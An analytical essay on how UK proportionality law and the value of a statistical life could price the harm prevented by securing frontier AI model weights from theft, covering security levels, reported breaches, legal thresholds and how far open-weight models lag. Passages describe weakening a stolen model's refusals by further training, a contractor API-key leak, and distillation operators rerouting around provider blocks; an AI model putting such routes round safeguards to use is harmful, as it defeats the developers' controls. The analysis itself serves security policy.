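# Putting a money value on the harm averted by preventing theft of frontier AI model weights

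## The proportionality test and the asset it protects

Companies that build advanced AI models have to decide how much to spend on protecting them from theft, and governments that regulate those companies have to decide how much spending to require. British safety law offers a test for such decisions. It requires a protective measure unless the measure's cost is grossly out of proportion to the harm it averts. Applying the test therefore requires a value for the harm, normally in money. Official figures supply much of that value for a factory explosion, but no official figure exists for the theft of a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. An analyst has to build the figure by valuing the different parts of the harm, which would come mainly from what other people did with the copy: cyberattacks or biological weapons, the spread of dangerous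 capabilities to states and groups that lacked them, and a faster, less careful race between rivals.

### What a thief would copy

A large language model converts a user's text into numbers, combines them with billions or trillions of stored numbers called weights, and converts the result into a prediction of the next fragment of text. It then adds that fragment to the text and repeats the calculation. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. The abilities the model gains in the process, from writing software to answering questions about virology, are stored in the weights.

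OpenAI and Anthropic invest billions of dollars in developing their models, according to an Israeli news report, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), but a thief can copy the result by file transfer at almost no cost. The thief can then run the model without the training data, the researchers, or any contact with the developer. Running it takes only the weights, a program that performs the calculation in the right order, and enough specialized chips. A competent team could adapt one of the programs readily available for open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download. Chips are harder to get, and their supply limits how many copies a thief can run at once.

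A stolen copy also runs without many of the developer's controls. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its invitation-only Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 differs in its wider set of blocking classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what passes between the user and the model. A thief who copied the weights of either would get the same unscreened model. Training teaches a model to refuse some requests, and a stolen copy keeps those refusals, but anyone who holds the weights can weaken the refusals with further training.

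An April 2026 incident shows the difference between using a model and holding its weights. According to the same commentary, people working for outside firms that label training data found a weakness in a platform used to gather that data. Through it they got hold of an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. For roughly two weeks, the key gave them access to Anthropic models including Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had restricted because of its hacking ability. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never reached the weights. If they had stolen the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access by canceling a key, and it might never have noticed the theft because it would still have had its own copy.

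### How well developers protect weights now

RAND, a US research institute, wrote the scale that most discussions of weight security use. It grades a developer's protection by the strongest attacker that the protection should stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who take opportunities as they find them.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: the standard operations of the most capable state hacking agencies.
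- SL5: the operations to which those same agencies give top priority.

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes this placement to two people familiar with the matter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) uses the same wording, but Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below SL3. The difference hardly matters against a determined state, since protection against states begins at SL4.

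The newspaper's evidence is open to dispute, because Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the story. But Anthropic's own account of its security supports the same conclusion, and a company's admission about itself deserves more trust than an anonymous rating. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said its protections were designed against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states that combine previously unknown software flaws, and said that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the higher standard of protecting against them.

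Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should be required to. ynet noted that stronger security may cost them a lot. A proportionality test has to determine how much more it is reasonable for them to do.

Much of the money buys mundane controls. The ten that Anthropic listed in August include two-person approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, and limits on outgoing bandwidth. Bandwidth limits work because weights are large files. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model over a 100-megabit-per-second line in about 22 hours. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, the same transfer would take about three months, giving the people who monitor the network more time to notice it.

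Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder because new computing sites come online at providers whose security varies in maturity, and because attackers gain from better models faster than defenders do. The company also pointed out that as developers verify customers more strictly and make it harder to train a rival model on their model's outputs, theft becomes more attractive compared with legitimate ways to get a model's abilities.

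As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. Several incidents since then have come close to such a theft without amounting to one. *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during security testing in September 2026. In October, criminals twice broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, reported that the intruders had gained access to incomplete model weights belonging to some customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentioned only datasets and "other AI-related data", and attributed the first attack to a well-known, financially motivated group.

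The thin record of known thefts is weak evidence that theft is unlikely, because victims may not know their weights were copied, or may know and keep quiet. Without a reliable count of past thefts, nobody can estimate the probability of theft from its past frequency, as an insurer would for warehouse fires. The estimate has to come from modeling attackers and defenses.

### The gross disproportion test

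The test goes back to the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An unsupported section of mine roadway had collapsed and killed a miner, and the court had to decide what precautions against such dangers were "reasonably practicable" for a mine owner. It held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. To justify doing no more, the owner must show a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

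The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies that ruling across industry. Its guide for new staff, *ALARP "at a glance"*, is named after the level to which employers must reduce risks, "as low as reasonably practicable". An employer must adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It may therefore have to adopt a measure whose cost exceeds its benefit, which a standard cost-benefit analysis would reject. HSE gives two extreme examples. It would be obviously disproportionate to spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but obviously proportionate to spend that much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

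Between such extremes, the decision depends on the disproportion factor (DF), the multiple of the benefit that the cost may reach before the obligation lapses. The courts have given no authoritative guidance on this factor. HSE states in its principles for cost-benefit analysis that it has no algorithm either, and that inspectors must judge case by case, but it does record some rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE submitted to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. Inspectors of other hazardous installations use similar figures. At a factor of 10, a measure that averts £1 million of expected harm could be compulsory even if it cost £10 million.

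HSE allows a higher factor where individuals face greater risk and where a major accident would do more extensive and severe damage. That reasoning seems to put a frontier model toward the upper end, but HSE had factories and reactors in mind, and it is harder to choose a factor for a theft whose consequences are very uncertain.

Cost-benefit analysis also has a limited role in the decision. Under HSE's principles, it cannot be the sole argument that a risk is low enough, and nobody may use it to undercut existing standards and good practice. In most cases, inspectors only compare what an employer does with recognized good practice. HSE says new technology may be an exception. Where no relevant good practice exists, the employer should follow the closest practice available, look for further measures that would reduce the risk, and expect to adopt them unless a comparison from first principles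 rules them out.

Protecting model weights against states fits that description well. A developer could not then defend itself by saying that no other developer meets the bar, because the presumption in favor of a further measure does not depend on a competitor having adopted it. But if one developer built an SL5 facility, its rivals would not automatically have to build one too, since HSE warns its staff against treating the high standard of a few employers as the legal minimum.

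HSE puts the burden of careful analysis on the party that wants to avoid spending. A company that relies on a cost-benefit analysis to reject a measure ought to vary the uncertain inputs and check whether the conclusion changes. This requirement is hard to meet for stolen weights, because the main input may be uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

The rule has critics in the nuclear industry, where those factors originated. In November 2025 a UK government taskforce led by John Fingleton published its Nuclear Regulatory Review. The taskforce argued that nuclear regulation had come to impose costs out of proportion to the risks, and it called for a more proportionate approach. The government accepted its recommendations in principle. An analyst who borrows the 1987 factors should therefore treat them as a convention under review.

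HSE wrote its guidance for hazards to workers and to people who live near dangerous plants, not for espionage. It is still useful for weight security because it has a settled answer to the shared question of what to demand of a company when an accident is unlikely, the damage would fall largely on outsiders, and the company pays for prevention.

### The value of a statistical life

To compare a sacrifice in money with a risk of death, regulators need a common unit. They get it from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose that each of 100,000 people faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying from some hazard, and that each would pay $130 to remove it. On average the hazard would kill one person in the group. Together the group would pay 100,000 × $130, or $13 million, to prevent that one death. This sum is the value of a statistical life (VSL). The calculation for a single person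 gives the same result:

VSL = payment ÷ reduction in risk = $130 ÷ (1/100,000) = $13 million

The $13 million in the example is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. It is not a sum that anyone has agreed to die for, and the person whose death the payment would prevent is unknown. Economists estimate the rate from the extra wages that workers receive in dangerous jobs, or from surveys that ask people what they would pay for safety. The rate holds for small risks spread over many people, and a catastrophe may not meet that condition.

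Governments publish official values for preventing a death. The US Department of Transportation set its figure at $13.7 million for 2024, while UK departments use roughly £2 million. The two governments rely on different kinds of studies, and at recent exchange rates the American value is about five times the British one. An analyst pricing the deaths from a stolen model can therefore change the answer by a factor of about five by choosing a different government's figure, without changing any assumptions about AI.

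### The test as a formula

With a money value for harm in hand, the test fits in one line. It requires the measure unless

cost > DF × Δp × H

Here Δp is how much the measure lowers the yearly chance that someone steals the weights. H is the expected harm from a theft, in money, compared with what would have happened without it. The product Δp × H is the measure's average yearly benefit, and DF is the factor by which the cost may exceed this benefit.

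In HSE's explosion example, 150 deaths at £2 million each come to £300 million, not counting injuries and damage. With a factor of 1, the test would require a £1 million measure if it lowered the chance of the explosion by at least 1 in 300. With a factor of 10, a reduction of 1 in 3,000 would be enough. HSE can call the case obvious because a measure that prevents the explosion far exceeds either threshold.

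Cost and probability must cover the same period. Security spending is often higher in the first year than afterward, so HSE adds up the costs over an appraisal period such as ten years, discounting later ones, and divides by the number of years. It discounts costs at 3.5% a year but health and safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5%, on the view that people value safety more highly as living standards rise. Without discounting, a vault-like data center that cost $1 billion to build and $100 million a year to run would average $200 million a year over a decade.

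Δp and H also have to describe the same thefts. If a measure stops criminals but not states, its H is the harm that criminals would do. An analyst who multiplied its Δp by the harm from a theft by a rival state would greatly overstate the measure's value.

One example will serve to show the method throughout, and all its numbers are invented. A frontier developer is considering a security measure that costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 3% to 1%. Separate modeling has supplied the two probabilities, and the analyst takes them as given. Δp is then 2 percentage points, or 0.02, and the test requires the measure unless

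$200 million > DF × 0.02 × H

A reduction of 0.02 a year prevents one theft every 50 years, on average, and would cost the developer $10 billion over that time. At a factor of 1, the measure breaks even if a single theft does $10 billion of harm. A higher factor lowers that threshold in proportion.

The result now depends on H, which is hard to get from developers' published risk assessments. In the summary of its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in February, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risks from its models from "very low" to "low", and on that basis judged that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". A verbal rating may be an honest way to express such an uncertain judgment, but the formula needs a dollar figure.

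## Why no standard price exists for the harm of a stolen model

H has no official price like the value of a statistical life (VSL), which works well for deaths at work and on the road. Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010) noted in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* that most VSL research concerns common hazards such as workplace and car accidents. The VSL is usable when a risk is small for each person, spread over many people, familiar enough for them to weigh against money, and measured in one unit, a death. Weight theft sometimes meets the first condition but mostly fails the others.

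### Where the VSL stops working

Most thefts would probably change each person's risk only slightly, and the method can be used to value changes that small. If a theft raised every American's chance of dying by one in a million, it would cause about 340 deaths on average. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $13.7 million per death, the harm would be roughly $4.7 billion.

The method fails for the worst outcomes. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones applied a value of $10 million per life to a 1% risk of death and got $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per head, which is about $86,000 according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Jones used the result to argue that spending 5% of national output a year on catastrophic risk could be justified, which is a reasonable use of a rough number. At a 10% risk,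 however, the same calculation gives $1 million per person, which most people do not have. The extra pay workers accept for slightly more danger reveals little about what they would give up to avoid a risk when the price exceeds their income.

The VSL is also the same whether people die separately or together. If 100,000 people each face an independent 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the expected number of deaths is one. It is also one if a single event has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing them all, so both risks have the same price under the VSL. The worst harms from a stolen model would resemble the single event, because an engineered pathogen or an attack on widely used software would hit many people at once.

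It is not clear that deaths in one large disaster deserve a higher price than the same number of deaths in small accidents. Robinson and colleagues cite a survey of 225 people in Britain, by Jones-Lee and Loomes, that found little sign that people value them more highly. The stronger objection to a standard price is that budgets are limited. Martin (2015) showed that simple cost-benefit analysis fails when a society faces several possible catastrophes, because averting each one may be worth its cost while averting all of them is not. If removing each of ten threats was worth 15% of national income and cost 12%, each would be worth removing on its own, but removing all ten would cost 120% of national income. The correct price for one catastrophe therefore depends on which others the society is paying to prevent.

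People's unfamiliarity with the risk is a bigger problem. The wage studies behind most estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) need good counts of deaths by occupation and workers who have some idea of the danger and can turn the job down. Viscusi and Zeckhauser pointed out that people don't accept the risk of terrorism voluntarily or receive a benefit for bearing it, and that heavily publicized attacks lead them to misjudge the risk badly. Weight theft is even further from a market, because nobody earns a higher wage for living in a world with a stolen frontier model, and there are no past losses from which people could learn what such a theft does.

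The UK Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) uses "uncertainty" only for cases in which nobody can attach probabilities to the possible outcomes. It also lists factors that make people worry more about a hazard, including newness and disagreement among experts about how the cause leads to the effect. Weight theft is new and experts disagree about how it would lead to harm, so any price the public put on it would partly reflect that newness and disagreement.

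The last condition, a single unit of harm, fails most clearly. Copying a file does not itself kill anyone. A thief has to decide to use the model or sell it, a buyer has to decide to attack someone, and defenders and governments then choose how to respond. Robinson and colleagues noted that the likelihood of a terrorist attack is very hard to estimate because terrorists act strategically, and a stolen model adds several more people whose choices matter.

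Deaths would also be only part of the damage. Robinson and colleagues describe a US analysis of a rule on travel documents at land borders, in which deaths made up 52% to 66% of the quantified harm from terrorism. Injuries, property damage and business disruption accounted for the rest, and the analysts left out public fear because they could not quantify it.

Some of the most important results of a weight theft, such as the spread of a capability or the loss of a lead over a rival, are not units of welfare. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) told agencies that when they measure effectiveness they should prefer final outcomes, such as lives saved, to intermediate ones, such as tons of pollution reduced or crashes avoided. A lost month of lead is an intermediate outcome, because the harm depends on who gained the month and what they did with it. Economists can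 put a price on an intermediate outcome, as they have for a ton of carbon dioxide, but only after modeling the damage that follows from it.

### A premium for deaths from terrorism

Terrorism is the closest hazard for which economists have tried to adapt the value of a statistical life (VSL), since it also involves rare and deliberate attacks. Robinson and colleagues made one such attempt, partly under a contract with US Customs and Border Protection. They took a VSL of $4.7 million in 1997 dollars from a wage study and adjusted it for inflation and rising incomes to $6.5 million in 2008 dollars. Then they looked for evidence that people would pay more to avoid a death from terrorism than an equally likely death at work, because terrorism is more dreaded, less controllable and harder to put a probability on.

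Robinson and colleagues found 15 relevant studies, of which only one, Viscusi (2009), covered terrorism. Viscusi had 1,108 Americans choose between policies that cost the same but prevented different numbers of deaths, from terrorist attacks in one case and traffic accidents in the other. They valued the two kinds of death about equally, and each at about twice a death from a natural disaster. Viscusi had reminded them of the death toll of September 11, 2001, so they may have answered with that attack in mind. Three other studies tested whether people pay more to reduce a risk when its probability is ambiguous, and generally found an increase of a factor of two or less. Robinson and colleagues concluded that a death from terrorism might be worth anywhere from the usual figure to twice that.

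The premium measures how much extra people would pay, per death, because a hazard is frightening or hard to judge. This is a minor gap in valuing a stolen model. The $10 billion break-even harm in the invented example equals about 730 deaths at $13.7 million each, or 365 if the analyst doubles the value. That adjustment does little to help an analyst who cannot tell whether a theft would lead to ten deaths or 100,000. Using the British value of life instead of the American one would change the answer more than the premium does.

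*Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* favors omitting the premium, valuing lives at the ordinary figure and adding the economic, social and psychological side effects of an attack case by case. This seems better for weight theft because it avoids counting the same fear twice. An analyst who doubled the value of each death to account for dread, and then added the cost of people staying away from airports, would count some of that dread again. A premium inside H may also duplicate an allowance outside it, because the disproportion factor can already be higher for more extensive damage.

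### Surveys about catastrophe

Researchers could instead ask people what they would pay for a lower risk of catastrophe. The answers would measure what respondents say they would pay for the scenario as they understood it, and respondents handle small probabilities badly. Suppose people would pay $50 to remove a risk of death whether they were told it was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Dividing the payment by the risk gives a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $500,000 in the first case and $50 million in the second.

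Real surveys have produced distortions of this kind. Itaoka and colleagues surveyed 1,513 people in Japan, and the results implied that a death from a nuclear power disaster was 60 times as bad as a death from the routine operation of fossil fuel plants. Robinson and colleagues, who reviewed the study, set the figure aside because the respondents seemed to have ignored how unlikely the disaster was. In a Swedish survey by Carlsson and colleagues, some people answered according to their own beliefs about the risk instead of the number they were given. *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect* (Manghi and Di Cagno, 2026) includes such differences in its experimental measure of how people perceive catastrophic risk, which captures how each person weights probabilities and how sensitive they are to losses.

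Other surveys ask about priorities and produce no price. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought society should devote far more resources to preventing human extinction, though they did not put it above every other issue. A regulator could cite this as public support for spending more, but could not use it in the formula.

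Some very large figures for willingness to pay come from economic models rather than surveys. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculated that a planner acting for the whole population would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to cut an immediate extinction risk from 10% to zero. The result is sensitive to the assumed rate at which extra consumption loses its value. At higher rates, the planner would either refuse to build transformative AI or give up almost all consumption to make it safe.

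Even a trustworthy figure for AI catastrophe as a whole would not be enough to price one company's security. Jones's $100,000 per person comes to about $34 trillion for the United States. A year of the $200 million measure would be worth $3.4 million if it removed one ten-millionth of that risk, and $3.4 billion if it removed one ten-thousandth. Whether the measure is worth its cost depends on the fraction of the risk it removes, which members of the public have no way to know.

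### Thresholds in AI laws

Legislators have listed deaths alongside dollar amounts in laws on frontier AI, so someone looking for a price might start there. California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, according to *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). Both laws impose duties on developers that depend on a definition of "catastrophic risk".

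California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, including storing it, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Treating the two thresholds as equivalent gives $20 million per casualty ($1 billion ÷ 50), about one and a half times the Department of Transportation's value for a death.

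The definition has odd consequences if it is read as a price. A serious injury would cost as much as a death, and an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million of damage would cost nothing, because it falls below both limits. The bill's history is also evidence against reading it this way. A California State Assembly committee analysis described an earlier version with a limit of more than 100 people and the same $1 billion, which implies $10 million per casualty. In a later Assembly analysis, the limit was 50 people. This change made the law cover smaller disasters, but it also doubled the implied price per casualty.

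The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature passed it, set the limit at 100 people or $1 billion. The amended definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), take effect on January 1, 2027, and match California's. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Congress has not passed, used the same numbers in its July text. That text would also require a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, but it includes no price for comparing them.

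| Law or bill | People killed or seriously injured | Property damage | Implied price per casualty | When theft of weights alone counts as an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | $20 million | if it results in death or bodily injury |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 or more | at least $1 billion | $10 million | if it gives evidence of increased risk of critical harm |
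| New York RAISE Act, as amended | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | $20 million | if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | $20 million | always |

The state laws' wording on theft makes them even less suitable as a measure of its harm. California counts unauthorized copying of the weights as a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report, only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law's separate whistleblower protections use a wider definition that includes thefts leading to property damage. California will publish yearly figures on critical safety incidents from 2027, and New York will do so from 2028 under the New York State Legislature's amending bill, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. These figures are unlikely to supply the missing history of losses, because developers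 need not report a theft that has hurt nobody and caused no catastrophe.

Much of the damage criminals might do with a stolen model may also fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. Both state laws count a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, if a gang directed a stolen model through an attack on a payment network, the attack would not count even if it caused more than $1 billion of losses. The federal bill would also cover a model's help in developing a cyber weapon. All of these texts exclude a fall in share value from property damage, so a drop in the developer's stock price after a theft would not count toward the $1 billion.

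Fines are also a poor guide to the harm. California caps them at $1 million per violation, and New York at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies are fined for failing to publish documents, report incidents or follow their own safety frameworks, regardless of how much harm a theft causes.

The thresholds mark where legislators wanted extra duties to apply, and an analyst can use them to choose what size of event to model. At the US value of $13.7 million per life, 50 deaths are valued at $685 million and 100 deaths at $1.37 billion, so the thresholds for deaths and for property damage at least describe disasters of similar size.

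### The dispute over pricing the harm at all

When a harm has no standard price, a government may decide not to price it, as American regulators have often done for security. Farrow and Shapiro (2009), in *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, found that security rules had largely gone without the benefit-cost analysis that major rules on transport, the environment and safety must undergo. One reason officials gave was that the probabilities and consequences were too complex or too poorly understood.

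Critics of monetization object that a figure gives false precision. The $4.7 billion calculated earlier looks as reliable as the official value of life used to calculate it, but it also depends on an assumed one-in-a-million risk. Critics also argue that a money total draws attention away from effects the analyst could not price. In the invented example, an analyst who priced only $6 billion of harm would multiply it by 0.02, get a yearly benefit of $120 million, and reject the $200 million measure at a factor of 1. Counting another $4 billion of unpriced harm, perhaps from a higher risk of war, would bring the measure to break-even. OMB warned in its 2023 guidance that monetized net benefits can mislead when important effects have no price. HM Treasury wanted numbers to "aid and not supplant judgment".

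Defenders reply that any decision about whether to buy a security measure implies a price. A developer that rejects the measure in the example as too expensive is acting as if H times the disproportion factor were below $10 billion, while one that buys it for its benefits is acting as if the product were at least that large. Writing the figure down lets others challenge it and compare it with what society pays to reduce other risks. HM Treasury expected consistent values to increase protection in some areas and reduce it in others where the benefits did not justify the cost. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that societies may have invested so little in reducing global catastrophic risks partly because nobody had expressed the benefit in money, which left it out of comparisons with other uses of the same funds.

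The defenders are right that the choice is unavoidable, but an implied price is weak evidence about the harm. Turning down the measure sets only an upper limit on what the developer thinks H is worth, and the developer may have turned it down because it was short of cash or engineers. The critics' objections apply mainly to publishing a single total. Much depends on whether officials who read the analysis will treat an unpriced harm as zero. An analyst can make that less likely by giving a range, listing the unpriced harms beside it in their own units, and calculating how large those harms would have to be to reverse the decision. Security regulators already do this calculation in break-even analyses.

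### Pricing the consequences instead of the theft

Usable prices do exist for many of the things that happen at the end of the chain. Analysts can value deaths with the VSL, injuries by medical costs and lost quality of life, damaged property by the cost of repair, and interrupted business by lost output. The workable approach is to price these final consequences and to treat the theft as an event that changes how likely they are:

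H = the sum, over all outcomes, of (change in probability due to the theft × size of the outcome × price per unit)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a theft adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. That adds ten expected deaths, or $137 million at the American value. The analyst then repeats the calculation for other outcomes, without counting the same deaths or losses twice.

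Proliferation and race acceleration have no separate price in this sum because they are already counted in the probabilities of the harms they lead to. A state's new hacking ability matters because of the attacks the state then carries out, and a narrower lead matters because it makes accidents and wars more likely. An analyst who priced both the lost lead and the war would count the same harm twice.

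The value of a statistical life (VSL) no longer describes what people could pay to avoid outcomes that would kill a large share of a population. For these outcomes, the analyst should report the estimated probability alongside the dollar total instead of multiplying the deaths by the VSL of $13.7 million.

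## Working out what the theft changes

Each term in that sum contains a change in probability, so the analyst has to compare two futures. In one, someone steals the weights. In the other, no one does, but rivals still train their own models, companies still publish new open-weight models, and criminals still use whatever they can download or rent. H is the difference in harm between the two. A harm that would have happened in both futures does not count toward H, even if the thief used the stolen copy to cause it.

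The comparison takes four steps:

1. Name the thief. A criminal gang and a state laboratory want different things and start with different resources.
2. List what that thief could already do with open-weight models, paid access and any models of its own.
3. Estimate the head start, which is the time until the thief would have had an equal model anyway.
4. Count only the extra harm within that time.

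Analysts can easily underrate what a thief could already do without the stolen model. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. If a gang did the same with a stolen model today, the theft would have added little harm, because the gang could have downloaded GLM-5.3 instead.

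The last two steps give a simple formula:

H = extra harm per year × head start in years

The extra harm per year is the sum from the previous section, calculated for a year in which the thief has the model and would otherwise have lacked an equally capable one. Suppose a gang would do $1 billion more damage a year with the model, and would have had an equally capable one in six months anyway. The theft starts the damage six months early, adding $500 million. The gang might use the stolen copy for years, but after six months it could do the same damage without it.

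The same stolen weights can give two thieves head starts of different lengths. Without the theft, a gang that cannot train a frontier model would have to wait until someone published one, so its head start lasts until then. A state laboratory could also build its own, so its head start ends when it would have finished that model or when someone publishes one, whichever comes first.

### When the multiplication fails

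The formula treats the extra harm as constant until the head start ends, but that harm would usually shrink because the thief's alternatives keep improving. If the gang's extra damage fell in a straight line from $1 billion a year to zero over the six months, the total would be $250 million, half of what the formula gives.

The early months after a theft can be more harmful still because defenders have had less time to prepare. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A thief who had copied the model in April 2026 could have attacked those flaws while most were still unknown. GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks on its own, arrived about five months later, after defenders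 had had time to fix some of them. A theft that seems only to bring an attack forward may therefore allow one that would have failed later.

Some harms that begin during the head start continue after it ends. A death is permanent, and a spy who uses a stolen model to enter a network may stay there long after equal models have become common. The analyst should therefore use the length of the head start to estimate the chance that such a harm begins, but count its whole cost, including costs in later years. For example, if having the model gave a thief an extra 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, a nine-month head start would add about 0.75 percentage points, which the analyst would multiply by the whole cost of the disaster.

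The formula is least accurate when the thief can build on the stolen model. A gang that only runs the model stays at one level of ability while everyone else catches up. But if a laboratory jumps nine months ahead and then improves the model at its usual pace, then one or even three years later it will still be nine months ahead of where it would have been without the theft.

The laboratory might even speed up. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Toby Ord, 2025) describes one method. Developers let a model work on problems for much longer than usual to get better answers, then train a new model to produce answers of that quality directly, and repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. The model guided a search through possible moves, and further training taught it to predict what the search would find. If the method worked as well for general abilities,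 a thief with enough chips could keep extending its head start. The analyst would then have to compare the laboratory's progress with and without the theft year by year, because the head start would have no fixed end.

### How far open-weight models lag

For a thief who cannot train a frontier model, the best evidence about the head start is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, compares the two on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standardized tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025.

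The average rose to six months when the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. This version fits the definition of a head start better, because a head start ends when the thief could have had an equal model without the theft, and two models can differ in ability even when the data are too noisy to separate them.

The figure for any single day depends on recent releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that on December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by one day daily until a better open-weight model appears. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

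All these measurements give the age of the closed model that open-weight developers have just matched, but a thief would presumably take the newest one. On Raschka's index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and nobody knows when an open-weight model will reach 368. An analyst who uses the past lag as the head start assumes that open-weight developers will keep up their recent pace.

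The lag also varies by ability. For hacking, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. This is Epoch's latest estimate for a specific danger, published in October. Britain's AI Security Institute found a slightly shorter lag for the previous generation. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on 70 short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

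CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model on hacking but a six-month-old one overall. An analyst estimating the cost of cyberattacks should therefore use a lag measured on hacking, and look for separate evidence on biology.

Public benchmarks probably make the lag look too short. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Edwards and Emberson suggest that open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests. Attackers face problems that nobody has tuned a model for, so the private tests seem a better guide to what a thief would gain. For a model already on sale in late 2026, any estimate of the head start from four to ten months is defensible.

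### Distillation, stolen methods and paid access

A rival can acquire much of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which is training a model on a stronger one's outputs. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called the practice "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development strategy.

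The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that US intelligence agencies said Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. Operators opened fraudulent accounts and sent requests through resellers that hid the requests' origin. When a provider blocked one route, the operators switched automatically to another. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns but did not accuse it of directing them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

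A company that can distill a model soon after its release has less to gain from stealing it, but nobody can infer the size of this effect from the volume of distillation traffic. According to Lawfare, Anthropic had reported 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Those figures measure how much effort the companies made, but not how many months they saved.

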